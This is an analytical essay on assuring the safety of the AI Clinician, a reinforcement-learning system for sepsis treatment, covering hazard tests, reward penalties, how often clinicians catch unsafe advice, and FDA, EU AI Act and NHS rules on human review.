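In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Experts don't agree on a safe dose for every patient, so the team used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios in which a particular choice would probably be dangerous. The scenarios cover too little and too much of each drug. They then counted how often these choices occurred at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III.

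| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians who made the choice | AI Clinician compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% | Less often |
| B: highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% | Less often |
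| C: no fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | 661 | 53.8% | No significant difference |
| D: highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | Mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg or more, central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, over 10 L of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% | Less often |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues used it to estimate whether a patient had too little or too much fluid, but acknowledged that it is a poor guide.

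Clinicians made one of the hazardous choices at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total. The AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079, about 7% fewer. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the differences because they treat every decision point as independent, although one patient with persistently low blood pressure can contribute many.

Scenario A accounts for nearly three quarters of the clinicians' hazardous choices, so the comparison depends heavily on whether leaving low blood pressure untreated was a mistake. Festor and colleagues found this choice more often in patients with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data probably also include some dying patients missed by the filter for withdrawn treatment. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022),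 two of the researchers call the chosen scenarios "unquestionably dangerous", but their paper is more cautious, noting for example that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage.

### Retraining the AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues changed the reward to discourage hazardous choices. They kept the reward for 90-day survival but subtracted 30 points, a value they found by trial and error, whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the four scenarios. The retrained system made hazardous choices at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than clinicians. It made them less often than the original AI Clinician in three scenarios, and its rate was not significantly different in the fourth.

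Retraining itself brought only a small improvement, as the retrained system still made 94% as many hazardous choices as the original. One reason may be that the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment for everyone in a group of similar patients. Suppose 20% of the patients in a group have a blood pressure below 55 mmHg. If the retrained system uses the same kind of groups, the average penalty for withholding treatment from the group is 6 points (0.2 × 30). The system will still recommend withholding treatment if the estimated value of doing so, before the penalty, is more than 6 points above that of the next best option. A rule that checked each patient's blood pressure before showing the advice would block every such choice, including the few that a doctor might have good reason to make.

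Festor and colleagues argue that making the policy safer did not reduce its performance much. They estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. The retrained policy was bound to score somewhat lower because its reward included the new penalties. But if survival still earned 100 points, as in the first AI Clinician study, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. That is implausible, so these estimates are weak evidence for their argument.

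### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

Jia and colleagues started from the clinical workflow rather than individual doses. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used a checklist of words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to ask how each step between a recommendation and the patient could go wrong. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: giving none when the patient needs one, giving one unnecessarily, giving the wrong drug, giving the wrong dose, changing the dose suddenly, and giving the drug late.

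They examined sudden dose changes in detail. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so a sharp reduction can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can cause very high pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, and a doctor accepting a sharp change recommended by the system because of automation bias.

In an earlier study, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had adapted the network designed by Raghu and colleagues and tested it on 2,160 patients. They then modified it in two ways. They gave the network information about how the vasopressor dose had changed, and added a penalty to its training objective:

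$$\lambda\,\max\bigl(|\text{recommended dose}-\text{previous dose}|-0.75,\;0\bigr)$$

Doses are in µg/kg/min, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| | Clinicians | Original network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abrupt change | 3% | 35% | 8% |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modifications removed more than three quarters of the abrupt changes. They also eliminated about three quarters of the estimated gain over clinicians, although some of that gain may not have been real.

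Jia and colleagues didn't test the modifications separately, so it is unclear which one helped. The penalty as published may have done little. The network recommends the dose with the highest estimated value, and a very small adjustment to the network usually leaves that dose unchanged. The penalty then doesn't change either, so it gives the usual training method no direction in which to adjust the network. The new information about dose changes may explain most of the improvement, unless the code implements the penalty differently from the published formula.

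The definition of an abrupt change is also narrow. Jia and colleagues represented the five dose levels by their medians: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from no drug to the highest level exceeds the limit of 0.75, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746 and doesn't count. The two jumps would have nearly the same effect on the patient. A network could therefore pass the test by giving a dose of 0.04 for one step before the highest dose.

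The 2021 safety case required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues judged that the modified network met this requirement, although 170 patients would have had a sudden change under it, compared with 60 under clinicians. A numerical limit set in advance would have made this judgement easier to check.

Jia and colleagues' safety case begins with the claim that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. They leave fluids for later and develop the argument for only one of the six vasopressor hazards. The argument relies on six barriers: the design of the network, its training data, its evaluation, information about which readings matter, alarms on the infusion pump, and clinicians with suitable training and procedures. For the barriers that concern the network, they cite their own results. They present no measurement of how well clinicians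 stop a dangerous change.

### What the hazard tests leave out

Both groups tested the learned policy as if patients would receive exactly what it recommended. They compared clinicians working alone with the policy acting alone, so neither study shows how often clinicians and the policy together would choose a hazardous treatment.

A safety case shouldn't assume that clinicians are an independent barrier. In scenario A, clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, so many would probably agree with a system that recommended the same. In scenario B, they gave the highest vasopressor dose to patients with high pressure only 2.5% of the time, so they would be much more likely to object. A single estimate of how often clinicians catch unsafe recommendations would hide this difference between hazards.

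Reducing one hazard can make another worse. A penalty for untreated low blood pressure makes the system more likely to start vasopressors quickly, while a penalty for abrupt changes makes it more likely to wait. Festor and colleagues' retrained system recommended more low doses of vasopressor, which might avoid both penalties, but nobody reported testing it for abrupt changes. Jia and colleagues also did not report testing their modified network on the four scenarios. A safety case needs test results for every hazard, all from the version that doctors will use.

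Festor and colleagues name further hazards they didn't test, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They also left the deployment stage of AMLAS for later. The Imperial simulation described earlier was the next step, and it provided the first measurements of how often clinicians caught extreme versions of such advice.

### Does clinician review make unsafe advice acceptable?

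Developers often argue that some mistakes by a system are acceptable because a clinician reviews every recommendation. This argument depends on clinicians catching the unsafe ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are unsafe, which is close to the retrained AI Clinician's rate of about 19 hazardous choices per 1,000 decision points. If clinicians catch 90% of the unsafe recommendations, 2 get through.

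But unsafe advice may be concentrated in cases where it is hard to recognise. Suppose 15 of the 20 fall in complex cases, where clinicians catch 60%, and 5 in simple cases, where they catch 95%. The number that get through is then

$$15\times0.40+5\times0.05=6.25$$

or about 6, three times as many as before. The overall catch rate is 69%. A study with equal numbers of unsafe recommendations in simple and complex cases would have measured 77.5% and predicted that only 4 or 5 would get through. The cases in a test therefore need to resemble those in which the system makes its mistakes.

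The Imperial simulation suggested that unsafe advice can shift a doctor's dose even when the doctor rejects the advice. Suppose this leads doctors to another unsafe dose in 2 of the about 14 cases in which they reject the advice. Patients then receive unsafe treatment in about 8 of the 20 cases.

Clinicians working alone make mistakes too. Suppose they would choose an unsafe treatment in 12 of the same 1,000 cases, with 2 of these among the 20 where the system's advice is unsafe and 10 among the 980 where it is safe. Suppose also that the system's safe advice corrects 4 of those 10 mistakes.

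| Unsafe decisions | Clinicians alone | With advice, if clinicians catch 90% | With advice, if complex cases are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 20 cases with unsafe advice | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| In the other 980 cases | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 14 |

With a 90% catch rate and no effect from rejected advice, the system prevents 4 unsafe decisions. Under the less favourable assumptions, it adds 2 unsafe decisions. Overall, advice turns about 6 more decisions from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. To improve on clinicians alone, the system would have to correct more than 6 of their 10 mistakes in the other cases.

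Clinician review can therefore support a safety case, but only if the rates of both kinds of change have been measured. These rates also determine how reliable the software has to be. If a hospital will accept 2 unsafe recommendations per 1,000 getting past review, the software can make 20 per 1,000 when clinicians catch 90% of them, but only about 6 when they catch 69%.

### The evidence a combined system needs

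A safety case for doctors working with a system needs evidence from before and after its introduction.

| Evidence | What it should establish |
|---|---|
| Hazard tests of the combined policy | How often doctors who have seen the advice choose each hazardous treatment |
| Measured catch rates | How often doctors reject unsafe advice, separately for simple and complex cases and for junior and senior doctors |
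| Limits of use | Which patients, departments and staffing levels the tests covered |
| Override logs | What the doctor would have done, what the system recommended and what the patient received |
| Monitoring | Whether the patients, the advice or the catch rates have changed |
| Conditions for switching off | How many unsafe events would stop its use, and who makes that decision |

Researchers need simulations to measure catch rates before a system reaches patients, because unsafe advice is rare in ordinary use. In the invented example, the system would have to make about 5,000 recommendations to produce 76 unsafe ones in complex cases, the number in the Imperial simulation. Experts would then have to review the advice to find the unsafe recommendations.

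Jia and colleagues designed a workflow in which the doctor records a dose, sees the system's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Comparing the initial and final doses in the log shows when advice changed a decision, and experts can review whether the change was an improvement. Jia and colleagues suggest dropping the initial recording step once people have gained confidence in the system. That would save time but remove the best way to find out whether doctors had come to trust the system too much. A hospital could keep the step for a random sample of decisions.

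A hospital should choose the conditions for switching the system off before it starts using it. Suppose the rate predicted in the safety case is 2 undetected unsafe recommendations per 1,000, and the hospital will stop using the system if experts find 6 or more in the first 1,000. If the prediction is right, the hospital would stop by chance less than 2% of the time. If the true average is 6.25 per 1,000, the rule would detect the problem only about 59% of the time. The hospital would therefore need to keep counting after the first 1,000 recommendations, and a single severe injury might justify stopping at once.

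Limits of use need similar care. A system tested on adults in intensive care could withhold advice for children and for patients receiving comfort care, and check that recent readings are available. These exclusions work only if the software or staff can reliably identify the patients concerned.

### What regulators ask of human review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices, and the law exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency distinguishes them. The current version, issued on January 29, 2026, is nonbinding guidance.

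Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must use medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss or that well-accepted sources support. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely mainly on the software.

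The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing the intended patients, the information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and its known limitations. It also recommends that the software alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. But the FDA doesn't consider this enough for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a single paper from 2004.

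The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. In another FDA example, software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests to suggest several intravenous fluids can be exempt if the professional can review the basis for its suggestions. A system that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock is more like the alarm because the decision is urgent, so it would probably count as a device even if a doctor approved every dose.

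Less urgent decisions are harder to classify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. According to Covington, the 2026 revision moved the time limit from the criterion on supporting decisions to the criterion on independent review but did not change the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions.

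The FDA's distinction also affects how developers present advice. A list of treatment options can meet the criterion on supporting decisions, but a specific treatment instruction cannot. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. These rules don't establish which format is safest, and in the experiment with 228 critical care physicians described earlier, lists of options didn't lead to better decisions than a single recommendation.

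Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Doctors who can override advice may still fail to do so when they should. In the invented example, they could have rejected all 20 unsafe recommendations, but about 6 got through.

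In England, two National Health Service standards require a safety case for health IT systems, DCB0129 from the manufacturer and DCB0160 from the organisation that puts the system into use. Jia and colleagues argued in 2021 that such standards assume conventional software and are not well suited to systems that learn from data. Dividing the work between manufacturer and hospital still makes sense for a combined system, because the manufacturer can test the recommendations for hazards but each hospital has to find out how its own doctors respond to them. Two hospitals with identical software may need different safety cases if only one has a senior doctor available all night.
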